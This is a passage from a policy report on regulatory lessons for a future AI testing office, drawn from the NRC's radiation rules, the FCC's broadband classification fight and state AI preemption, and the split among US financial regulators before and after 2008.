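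Builders in the 1960s worked to fairly informal standards, and the regulator's demands for quality control became more specific during the 1970s. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC then required more proof that builders were following safe practices, and the productivity of nuclear construction dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the accident. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, delays to these plants increased greatly and their costs rose steeply.

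The accident does not explain everything, however. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American cancellations came before it, when the industry already faced uncertain demand and growing competition. A well-run project could also apparently cope with the new rules. Plants under construction in 1979 fared very differently from one another, and St. Lucie-2 in Florida took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which the Breakthrough Institute considers fairly competitive.

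The features of the mandate that encourage a ratchet also date from the 1970s. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress removed this conflict of interest by giving regulation to the new NRC, but this also left the regulator with no duty to consider whether anyone built a plant. ALARA became a general requirement in the same decade. The people who made these decisions already had about twenty years of experience with civilian reactors.

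Founding regulators later would therefore not have prevented the ratchet in requirements. A country that founded its first nuclear regulator in 1979 would probably have begun with strict rules and the same fear of blame. An older institution has more time to collect requirements, but many of them are prompted by accidents, which also happen in countries that have put off founding a regulator.

The three mechanisms would affect the Model Testing Office to different degrees. The Office would certainly get the blame if it passed a model that later helped someone start an epidemic, and it would get no credit for quickly passing useful models. Changing the rules partway through a project would do less harm than it did with nuclear plants, because training a model takes months rather than years and a developer can alter it afterwards without physical rebuilding. But a duty to keep risk "as low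 as reasonably achievable" would be even more open-ended for AI than for radiation, because AI risk has no unit like the rem, and without one nobody could set a maximum price for removing each unit of risk.

### Attempts to reverse it

In July 2024, Congress tried to correct the NRC's one-sided incentives through the ADVANCE Act. The Act ordered the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency kept its duty to protect the public. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new statement that describes its job as enabling the safe use of nuclear technology. The new mission addresses the problem of blame by giving legislators a reason to criticise the agency for needlessly preventing plants. Its effect on costs is still unknown, because no plant has gone from application to operation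 under it and much else has changed at the NRC since.

President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to revise its regulations generally, to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, and to consider fixed limits below which it would treat radiation as safe. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA but refused to set a safe threshold, because it found that the scientific evidence did not support one. It kept the linear model as the best available.

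The proposal keeps the main dose limits and replaces ALARA with a "graded approach". Operators would have to take specified precautions, such as training and monitoring, once they expected doses to reach certain percentages of the limits. They would know when they had done enough, which they never could under ALARA. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change would make the rules clearer without making them less safe, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). He expects little change at existing plants, but thinks designers of new reactors will find it easier to decide how much shielding they need. The savings are hard to predict, since neither Eash-Gates and colleagues nor Forsyth and colleagues estimated what ALARA costs.

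Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees with the NRC about the science but objects to its proposal. If every dose carries some risk, he argues, then abandoning ALARA would let workers and the public receive more radiation to save the industry money. He told KIRO 7 that some parts of the proposal, especially on radioactive emissions, could raise permitted doses in certain cases, though not above the overall cap. The NRC answers that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that plants will keep doses low anyway because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. The argument about expense is a good one, but the argument about limits is harder to reconcile with the linear model the agency has just reaffirmed, under which a dose below the limit is less dangerous but not safe.

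Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026. The NRC had said it expected to finish within months, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule by mid-November, so ALARA remains a requirement for the civilian plants it regulates. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

Other parts of the order have moved faster. In October the NRC finished what it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The change lets companies that have tested a reactor with the Energy or Defense Department reuse the results when they apply for a commercial licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections that some of the results could be classified, which would weaken independent civilian oversight. The NRC added a clause confirming that its safety standards still apply.

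On 3 November the NRC published new rules for the hearings in which opponents can challenge a licence. The rules set strict deadlines and apply to cases announced on or after 3 December. K&L Gates notes that the NRC dropped two of its original proposals after the comment period, including one that would have limited non-lawyers' right to represent others.

Two weeks later the agency moved to narrow the work of its advisory committee on reactor safety, which had warned in 2019 against believing that new designs are perfect. Under the new rule, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would no longer regularly review the NRC's research, and it would lose its right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the starting date, unless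 significant objections arrive by 17 December. The committee's chairman has supported the change. Ending the committee's right to recommend regulations removes one source of new requirements, but also one way for the agency to learn of a danger it has missed.

ALARA lasted 50 years, but the NRC proposed to abolish it about 14 months after a president told it to reconsider, and needed no new statute to do so. The obstacle to loosening the old requirements had been mainly political, and it ended when someone with authority over the agency was willing to take the blame.

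But a regulator needs experienced people to tell a useless requirement from a useful one, and the NRC is losing them. It has had unusually high staff turnover and cuts across its workforce, and the White House's 2027 budget plan would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and that interns and fellows would replace them. He warned that the agency would eventually ask its remaining staff to do more than they can.

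## Legal categories the technology outgrew: the Communications Act and the internet

The NRC could propose abolishing ALARA without asking Congress because the requirement was in its own regulations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, has had much less freedom with the internet. Congress divided communications services into legal categories, and what the FCC may do about a service depends on its category. People fought for more than twenty years over which category home broadband belonged in, until a court decision in January 2025 largely ended the dispute.

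Such a category can matter more than any power the legislature grants. Suppose the Model Testing Office's founding law let it inspect and forbid "public assistants" but only request information about "research software". If a company sold one system that served as both, the Office's power over it would depend on which category it was put in, however dangerous it was.

### From telephone lines to information services

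The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC. Title II of the Act covers common carriers, businesses that must serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. A telephone company had to charge just and reasonable prices, could not unreasonably favour one customer over another, and needed permission to build or abandon long-distance lines. Congress took many of these duties from laws it first wrote for railways in the 1880s. The duties suited a telephone network that mostly belonged to one company, AT&T.

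By the 1960s businesses were connecting computers to telephone lines, and the FCC had to decide whether to regulate what the computers did. It opened the first of its three Computer Inquiries in 1966. In 1971 it decided to separate communications from data processing and to judge services that combined the two case by case. This worked badly because computers were spreading through the telephone network and more and more services combined the two.

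In 1980, at the end of the second inquiry, the FCC divided services into basic and enhanced instead. A basic service only moved a customer's information from one place to another. An enhanced service did more with it, such as storing messages or letting the customer search a database. Basic services stayed under Title II, while the FCC left enhanced services almost unregulated. But a telephone company that sold enhanced services over its own lines also had to sell the use of those lines to competitors on the same terms.

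Congress put a similar division into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which amended the 1934 Act. "Telecommunications" means carrying information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a "telecommunications service" and is a common carrier. An "information service" offers a capability for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". Most of that wording came from the 1982 antitrust settlement that broke up AT&T. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the two categories are mutually exclusive, and that the FCC has far less authority over information services.

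The FCC had taken nine years to replace a test that did not work, and after 1996 only Congress could replace the new test.

### How one broadband line fits both definitions

Suppose a woman types the name of a video site into her browser and watches a film. Her broadband company carries her request to the site she chose and carries the film back unedited, as she expects. On this description, she is buying telecommunications from the broadband company, and the video site is the information service.

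But the line also lets her retrieve information stored elsewhere, which is one of the capabilities in the other definition. Her broadband company helps her do it. Computers on the internet find each other by number, so when she typed a name, the company's domain name system looked up the number. The company may also cache popular material, which means keeping copies close to her home so that it arrives faster. On this description, she is buying an information service that happens to include some transmission.

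People who favour the telecommunications label point out that callers could once ring a number for a recorded weather forecast, and nobody thought this made the telephone company an information service. They add that the Act's definition of an information service excludes any capability used only to manage a telecommunications network, and that looking up addresses is such a use. Their opponents reply that customers never buy the transmission alone, and would have little use for a broadband line that could not find a website.

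In 1996 most people reached the internet by dialling a telephone number. The telephone company sold them the line, a separate company such as America Online sold them internet access, and each business had its own legal category. The ambiguity became important when cable companies began selling the line and the access as one product.

### The classification from 2002 to 2024

In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable broadband was an information service. At the time, cable companies supplied email accounts, news pages and web hosting along with the connection, and the FCC thought customers were buying a single combined product. The ruling meant that cable companies did not have to open their lines to rival internet providers. Telephone companies, which sold a very similar service over copper wires, still had to open theirs until the FCC reclassified that service too in 2005.

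Brand X, a small Californian internet provider, challenged the FCC's cable ruling. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2005, by six votes to three, because it found the Act ambiguous about what a cable company "offers" and let the FCC choose between the possible readings. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a car dealer offers cars and does not separately offer their engines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared cable companies to a pizzeria that delivers, which plainly does offer delivery. Justice Breyer joined the majority but thought the FCC's choice lawful "though perhaps just barely", according to *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, an account of the later litigation by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

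The FCC soon wanted some of the authority it had given up. In 2007 customers discovered that Comcast, a cable company, was interfering with file-sharing traffic. The FCC told it to stop, citing net neutrality, the principle that a broadband provider should not block, slow or favour lawful traffic. Comcast sued, and the FCC relied on its ancillary authority, an implied power to do what is reasonably necessary to carry out its express duties. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Comcast because the FCC had cited only general statements of policy by Congress and no specific duty.

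Later that year the FCC adopted formal rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, but left broadband classified as an information service. Verizon challenged the rules, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck most of them down. The court accepted that broadband companies had the means and motive to interfere with traffic, and that a different part of the 1996 Act gave the FCC some power to respond. But it held that the rules imposed common carriage, a duty to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms, which the Act does not allow the FCC to impose on an information service. Only a rule requiring companies to disclose their practices survived.

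In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II. It argued that people now bought broadband mainly to reach other companies' services, such as Gmail and Netflix, and hardly noticed their provider's own email. It also waived the parts of Title II that made little sense for the internet, including advance approval of prices, under a power Congress had added in 1996. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016 as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

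In December 2017, under Ajit Pai, the new chairman appointed by President Trump, the FCC returned broadband to the information category, citing domain names and caching, and repealed the rules. Mozilla sued. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit again deferred to the FCC, because the Supreme Court had approved much the same reading in 2005. Judge Patricia Millett agreed that precedent required this but feared the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service".

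The Mozilla decision also revealed how many other things depended on the category. The court told the FCC to reconsider three of them:

- Public safety. In 2018 Verizon had slowed a Californian fire department's connection during a wildfire, after the department exceeded a data limit. Verizon called this a customer service mistake.
- Utility poles. Telecommunications companies have a federal right to attach their cables to poles, and it was unclear whether a company that sold only broadband would keep it.
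- Subsidies. The FCC's Lifeline programme, which helps poor households pay for telephone service, needed a new legal basis to pay for broadband.

These have little to do with whether a provider may slow down a video site. But Congress had attached them all to one classification, so the FCC could not change its policy on blocking without affecting them too.

In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC moved broadband back into the telecommunications category and restored the 2015 rules. Companies challenged the order in eight appeals courts, and a lottery sent the combined case to the Sixth Circuit. That court suspended the rules before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025.

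### Why the meaning stopped moving

The FCC could change its position so often because of the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision. A court reviewing an agency's interpretation of a law first asked whether the law was clear. If the law was ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. In the Brand X case, the Supreme Court added that an agency could later switch to another reasonable interpretation if it explained why.

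This made an old statute fairly flexible for the FCC, which applied the unchanged 1996 wording to new facts, such as people's move from their provider's email to Gmail. But its interpretation changed more with elections than with technology. Broadband worked much the same way in December 2017 as in February 2015. Apart from the order against Comcast, which a Republican chairman supported, Democratic majorities on the commission extended regulation and Republican majorities withdrew it.

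In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now determine the best reading of a statute for themselves. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch used the FCC's four reversals on broadband as an example of what was wrong with the old doctrine.

The Sixth Circuit was the first court to classify broadband without deferring to the FCC. The judges wrote that this approach let them "end the FCC's vacillations". All three held that broadband is an information service because it offers customers a capability to retrieve information, by connecting them to websites and shops that other people run. They put mobile broadband in a similar, lightly regulated category. The judges relied on the Act's wording, so they did not need the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance.

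An agency can still try to persuade a court. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that judges may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with what the agency said before. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged the FCC's expertise but thought the question was about the meaning of words, and it counted the reversals against the agency. The emphasis on consistency could be awkward for regulators of a fast-moving technology. An agency that changes its interpretation because the technology has changed will also look inconsistent, and will have to convince a court that it was not just responding to an election.

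The classification is now much harder to change, though not impossible. The Sixth Circuit's decision does not bind other appeals courts, and in January 2025 the D.C. Circuit still had a pending case about the 2017 repeal in which it could have read the Act differently. The advocacy groups that had defended the 2024 order decided in August 2025 not to go to the Supreme Court. Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act. The Congressional Research Service lists bills from 2019 and 2022 that would have done so, but none became law. Some would have put broadband under Title II, and others would have added a few net neutrality rules without putting it there.

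Chevron may have contributed to this failure. As long as the FCC could reverse the classification, each side could hope to get everything it wanted after the next election, so it had little reason to compromise in Congress. Since the decision, the rule has favoured broadband companies, and only their opponents need to change it. The companies are in the same position as the President in the simplified version of McCubbins and colleagues' model, who vetoes a correction because the law's effect happened to shift in his favour.

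### What the freeze cost

The decision changed little at first because the 2024 rules had never taken effect, but it took away the federal government's ability to impose such rules later without Congress. How much this matters depends partly on whether such rules did any good. People still dispute that, and the best-known dispute is about investment.

Pai's FCC justified the 2017 repeal partly by citing the economist Hal Singer, who found that twelve large broadband companies had invested 5.6% less in 2016 than in 2014. Singer excluded some spending he thought irrelevant, such as AT&T's in Mexico. Free Press, a group that campaigned for the rules, counted all publicly traded providers and found they had invested about 5% more in the two years after the 2015 order than in the two years before. Neither comparison is strong evidence of what caused the change, because a mobile company that has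 just finished building one generation of its network will spend less whatever the law is, and companies plan large projects years ahead.

The economist Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (2022) by comparing developed countries over about twenty years. They estimated that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre by more than a fifth. This is better evidence than a comparison of two years in one country. But the countries' rules differed from one another and from Title II, and governments may adopt such rules for reasons that also affect investment. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's optimistic account of the repeal only as a reasonable judgement, and in 2024 the FCC itself called the evidence inconclusive. If Briglauer and colleagues are right, freezing broadband in the information category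 has probably helped investment.

The blocking that some supporters of the rules predicted did not become widespread after 2017 either. The rules may have been unnecessary, or companies may have held back because several states had passed their own rules or because they expected the FCC to change its mind again. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that providers who had been cautious because they expected another FCC reversal might now experiment.

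The state laws are the clearest consequence of the classification. The 2017 order also tried to bar states from regulating broadband. The D.C. Circuit rejected that part of the order in the Mozilla case because an agency without authority to regulate something generally cannot stop states from regulating it. California and Washington passed net neutrality laws that cover every provider in the state, while Colorado, Maine, Oregon and Vermont imposed conditions on providers that sell to the state government. New York went further by requiring providers to offer cheap plans to low-income households, and a federal appeals court upheld that law in 2024.

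So a classification meant to protect companies from price controls exposed them in New York to price controls that the FCC had declined to impose even in 2015 and 2024. AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state when the law took effect. According to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*, a cable group has argued that the FCC can use new rules meant to speed up construction to stop states from regulating prices. People who value local experiments may prefer this mixture of laws to a single federal rule, and because of it the freeze did not leave broadband customers unprotected everywhere. But national companies must follow different rules in different states, which neither party had intended.

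### The case for the enhanced-services category

Some people think the old categories were a success. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, a 1999 working paper by FCC lawyer Jason Oxman, argued that the internet had grown as it did because the FCC kept traditional telephone regulation away from it. In 1985, someone could start an online service without the FCC's permission or approval of its prices. From 1983 the FCC also exempted enhanced services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local phone companies. An internet provider could therefore rent ordinary business lines at a flat rate, and its customers could stay online for hours for the price of a local call.

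The division between basic and enhanced services, drawn in 1980, is a strong argument that early categories don't always do harm. The officials who drew it did not foresee the web, but it worked well for the web for about twenty years. It worked because they said little about enhanced services beyond leaving them unregulated, and so made few assumptions that could turn out to be wrong.

However, the light treatment of enhanced services was only part of the policy. Telephone companies were common carriers, so they had to connect their customers' calls to internet providers, including competitors such as America Online. This allowed thousands of small providers to reach customers. When the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, it kept the freedom from regulation but dropped the duty to share the lines. Both sides in the net neutrality dispute could therefore claim to be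 defending the policy that had built the internet, though each was defending only part of it.

The category that helped in 1990 may have fit poorly by 2010, when most homes could choose between only one or two fast connections. An AI law that exempts a class of systems because they are new and harmless might follow a similar course. The exemption could do a lot of good for years, but by the time it stopped making sense, its beneficiaries would be large enough to defend it.

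### 1934 and 1996

By 1934 Americans had been using telephones for more than fifty years, AT&T's dominance was well established, and Congress had regulated interstate telephone service in some form since 1910. Title II fitted that industry when Congress wrote it and for decades afterwards, so it is an aged mandate. If Congress had waited until 1944, or even 1964, it would have written almost the same law and still known nothing about broadband.

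The 1996 amendments are harder to classify. The line between basic and enhanced services was sixteen years old by then, and it accurately described the telephone network and dial-up internet. But cable companies were just beginning to sell fast connections, and within ten years broadband had overtaken dial-up in American homes. Congress fixed its definitions before internet access had taken its lasting form, so the mandate was premature for broadband.

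Waiting might have helped somewhat, because by 2001 legislators could see that cable and telephone companies were selling similar connections under different rules. But they would have had to pass a law that at least one large industry opposed. In 2002 the House passed a bill to free telephone companies' broadband from some of their duties to competitors, but the Senate never passed it. In Callander's race between learning and political power, learning seems to have nearly lost by then.

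Congress would have helped more by leaving the boundary in the FCC's own rules, where it had been until 1996. The FCC could then have created a third category for broadband, with a ban on blocking but without the duties that came from railway law. It tried to approximate this in 2015 and 2024 by applying Title II and waiving most of it, but the attempt failed because the Act recognises only two categories. With the freedom to create a third, the FCC would probably still have reversed itself after elections, but it would not have had to fit broadband into a category meant for either telephone calls or databases.

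In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, within limits that courts enforce. Under *Chevron*, Congress could use a vague word and rely on the agency to adapt it. If Congress now wants the Model Testing Office to be able to redefine the systems it covers, it has to write that into the law. Otherwise, a judge may decide what "AI model" means when the first company sues, and the Office would be held to that meaning.

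The 1996 definitions are the best example so far of an early mandate that proved hard to change. However, the FCC was already 62 years old when Congress adopted them, so they are evidence against writing uncertain categories into a statute rather than against founding an institution too early.

### The FCC and state AI laws

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FCC to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the agency's work under the Communications Act. That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency might be able to block "heavy handed" state laws, although experts doubted it, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

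In December, the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) told Carr to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could easily conflict with such a standard. Carr told senators that month that the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

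The FCC does not appear to have done so by the end of November 2026. The order gave it 90 days from the day the Commerce Department published a list of burdensome state AI laws. That list was due on 11 March 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had not made it public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, and does not mention any action by the FCC.

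The FCC has also asked about state AI laws in a separate inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. For legal authority, Carr relies mainly on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state rules that effectively prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, two of them Republicans. They wrote that a power broad enough to cover decisions made by software would let the FCC regulate everything from self-driving cars to the practice of law. INCOMPAS, a trade association, supported the inquiry on the narrower ground that states might restrict the use of AI to manage networks or detect fraud.

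INCOMPAS has a point about network management, since the FCC could plausibly step in if a state banned the software that a telephone company needs to route calls. But that would not justify a disclosure standard for companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which do not provide telecommunications services.

*Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supported the net neutrality rules, reviews the other possible sources of authority and finds none that would work. Ancillary authority has to support a duty that Congress gave the FCC, as the Comcast case showed, and Congress has given it no duty concerning AI. The D.C. Circuit has also held that the FCC's authority does not extend beyond transmission. In 2005 it struck down a rule that would have made television manufacturers build in copy protection, because the protection worked only after the broadcast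 had arrived. A chatbot's work also falls outside transmission, because it happens before the answer is sent.

Public Knowledge suggests that AI may not even be an information service, because people reach it through broadband, which is no longer a telecommunications service. This seems mistaken. The Act requires only that an information service use telecommunications, meaning transmission, and a broadband line still transmits data whatever its legal category. But even if AI is an information service, the FCC gains little, because it has so little power over information services.

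The FCC partly created this obstacle. In 2017 it argued that it should have almost no authority over broadband, and courts have since held that it cannot override state laws where it has no authority. The agency would now have to claim more power over AI, which merely travels over broadband lines, than it has over the lines themselves. Before *Loper Bright* in 2024, it could have proposed a creative interpretation and hoped that courts would defer to it. Now a court would look for the best reading of definitions from 1996, and it is hard to see how that reading could allow a disclosure rule for AI models.

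Public Knowledge thinks the administration turned to the FCC because no other federal agency had the power to override state law and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction. If so, not having an AI institution also has a drawback, because a government in a hurry will give the job to whichever agency already exists.

Congress could supply the missing authority. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November 2026 Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep stricter laws, and Democrats will control the House from January.

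## Jurisdiction divided by product: US financial regulators, shadow banking and crypto assets

The FCC's power over broadband depended on broadband's legal category. In American finance, the category also determines which agency is in charge, because several agencies each regulate certain kinds of company or product. A business that gives an old activity a new legal form may therefore get a different regulator, or none.

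Suppose a pension fund owns a carmaker's bonds and fears a default. It could buy insurance, and a state regulator would make the insurer hold reserves to pay the claim. It could buy an option to sell the bonds at a fixed price, which is a security regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Or it could enter into a credit default swap, a private contract in which it pays a regular fee and a bank or other firm promises to cover the loss. From 2000 to 2010, hardly any federal rules applied to the swap itself. The seller takes on much the same risk in all three cases, so one that wants to avoid reserve and disclosure requirements will prefer to offer the swap.

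### An agency for each crisis

The US system of financial regulation grew piecemeal over about 150 years, mostly in response to crises, according to GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016). The table lists the main federal agencies. A thrift is a savings institution that mainly makes home loans, and a futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

| Agency | Founded | Problem at the time | What it covers |
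|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 1863 | Competing banknotes and Civil War debt | Banks with a national charter |
| Federal Reserve | 1913 | Bank runs | State-chartered banks that join it, and companies that own banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 1933 | Bank failures in the Depression | Other state-chartered banks, and deposit insurance |
| SEC | 1934 | The stock market crash of 1929 | Shares, bonds, brokers and investment funds |
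| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 1974 | The spread of futures beyond farm products | Futures, and most swaps since 2010 |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | 1989 | More than 1,000 thrift failures in a decade | Thrifts and their parent companies, until its abolition |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2010 | The crisis of 2007 to 2009 | Mortgages, cards and other consumer products |

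The states charter banks of their own and regulate insurance.

Congress usually created these agencies only after a crisis, and it fitted each one's mandate to the crisis that had just occurred. Waiting therefore did not produce broad or lasting mandates.

A bank's regulator depends on its charter, the licence under which it operates, and the bank chooses the charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, switched to a thrift charter. This put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. GAO reports that people who later wanted a single consumer agency complained that the system let companies pick the most accommodating regulator.

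### Banking without a bank supervisor

A bank borrows from depositors, who can take their money back at any time, and lends to people who will repay over years. If every depositor asks for the money at once, even a sound bank cannot pay them all. The government therefore insures deposits and lends to banks in an emergency. In return, supervisors examine the banks and require them to hold capital to absorb losses.

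A money market fund offers savers something much like a bank account. They buy shares at a dollar each and can sell them back for a dollar on any day. The fund lends their money to companies by buying commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt. Legally, savers hold shares in an investment fund, so the SEC regulates the fund. In 2008 the SEC's rules limited what a fund could buy but did not require it to hold capital, and savers normally had no deposit insurance.

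Investment banks did much the same through repo. A firm sells bonds in the evening and agrees to buy them back in the morning for slightly more, which amounts to an overnight loan secured on the bonds. If it holds $100 billion of mortgage bonds and lenders will advance 98% of their value, it needs only $2 billion of its own money. If the lenders become nervous and will advance only 95%, it must find another $3 billion by the next day, more than it first put in. This is a bank run in which other financial companies take the place of depositors. All such activity outside ordinary banks is called shadow banking.

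Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that relied heavily on repo, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with more than $60 billion, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of its assets. Investors who withdrew first got a full dollar per share and left the loss to the rest, so investors rushed to withdraw. On 16 September the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Savers pulled money from other money market funds too, the commercial paper market seized up, and companies that depended on it had trouble borrowing. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later traced the damage from the fund to General Motors, in remarks that Crane Data reproduces. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, which had not paid for this insurance in advance as banks do.

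The SEC regulated both Lehman and the fund. It supervised Lehman's parent company under a voluntary programme, which it abandoned that month. The SEC's limited powers and methods were therefore a bigger problem than gaps in coverage. Its job was to protect investors through disclosure and fair dealing, and it had no emergency lending or insurance scheme to stop a run.

### AIG and the law of 2000

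American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurer, and state regulators supervised its insurance companies. Because the group also owned a small thrift, the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the parent company. Another subsidiary sold credit default swaps on securities backed by home mortgages. As the securities lost value, the buyers of the swaps demanded collateral. Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion in July 2007, according to *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (ThinkAdvisor, 2011). By September 2008 AIG could not meet the demands, and the Federal Reserve rescued it in return for a stake of about 80%.

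AIG was not eligible for the emergency lending the Federal Reserve had opened to investment banks in spring 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, reports that New York Fed officials met AIG's thrift regulator in August, a month before the rescue. The thrift regulator had authority over the whole group. Its main weakness was capacity, because its experience was in home loans and AIG was a global insurer with a large derivatives business.

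No agency set rules for the swaps themselves, because Congress had removed them from regulation in 2000. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, futures had to trade on a regulated exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* explains that swaps can work very much like futures, and that trillions of dollars in private contracts might have become unenforceable if a court had ruled that swaps were futures. The 2000 law ended this risk by stating that the Commodity Exchange Act did not apply to contracts between financial institutions and other qualified parties. It also kept the SEC from regulating them.

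Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, blamed the lack of authority over credit derivatives on the division between the SEC and CFTC. In the Los Angeles Times' *Regulator's farm roots tangle effort*, she said the two agencies had fought over these products and Congress settled the fight by keeping both away. She thought a single regulator would have kept the authority. But Congress could have exempted swaps from a single regulator too. Banks wanted certainty about their contracts, and a group of senior financial officials had recommended an exclusion in 1999. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC until that year, had warned about unregulated derivatives and found little support in the government.

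Stout (2011) argues in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* that the 2000 law caused the crisis more than any change in the markets did. Stout writes that Congress removed centuries-old legal limits on private speculation in derivatives all at once. If so, the failure came from Congress updating the mandate in the wrong direction, and had little to do with failing to update an old one. By then, swaps had been in use for about twenty years and the industry was strong enough to get its way, which is the danger Callander sees in acting late.

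Stout probably puts too much weight on one law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) finds little consensus on the relative importance of the crisis's causes. Washington Mutual, a thrift with a full-time supervisor, failed because of bad home loans. AIG also lost billions by lending out securities owned by its insurance companies, which state regulators supervised. Still, the missing rules would have limited AIG's swaps. On a futures exchange, traders must cover their losses every day, so a firm that keeps losing runs out of money before its position grows very large. Because nobody had to report private swaps, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve did not know in September 2008 which institutions would lose money if AIG failed, or how much.

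### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put swaps under rules much like those for futures. Most standard swaps between financial firms now go through a clearinghouse, a company that stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Firms also report all swaps to a database. The share of American swaps going through clearinghouses rose from about 15% in 2007 to about 75% in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service.

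The Act also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave the new consumer bureau duties that seven agencies had shared. But it added new boundaries between regulators. The bureau examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while the older agencies generally examine smaller ones. The CFTC regulates swaps on broad indexes of companies' debt, and the SEC regulates swaps on a single company's debt. A dealer who sells both must follow two sets of rules, and GAO found that some of the differences between them made the markets less efficient.

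Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of the regulators, to deal with risks that fall between agencies. The council can place a large company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but it can only make recommendations about broader risks. In 2012 it pressed the SEC to strengthen the rules for money market funds, and the SEC did so in 2014. Investors rushed to withdraw money from some of the funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds a second time. GAO advised Congress in 2016 to match the council's powers to its job, but by February 2025 nobody had introduced a bill to do that.

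### Why the SEC and CFTC remained separate

President George W. Bush's Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, proposed merging the SEC and CFTC in 2008, and the Los Angeles Times reports that President Obama had wanted to do the same. The obstacle was in Congress, where the agriculture committees oversee the CFTC, because futures trading began with grain, and the banking and financial services committees oversee the SEC. A merger would have taken authority from one set of committees, along with the campaign contributions that follow it. Michael Barr, an assistant Treasury secretary, acknowledged that the administration had weighed the likely opposition and chosen to focus on the rules for derivatives instead.

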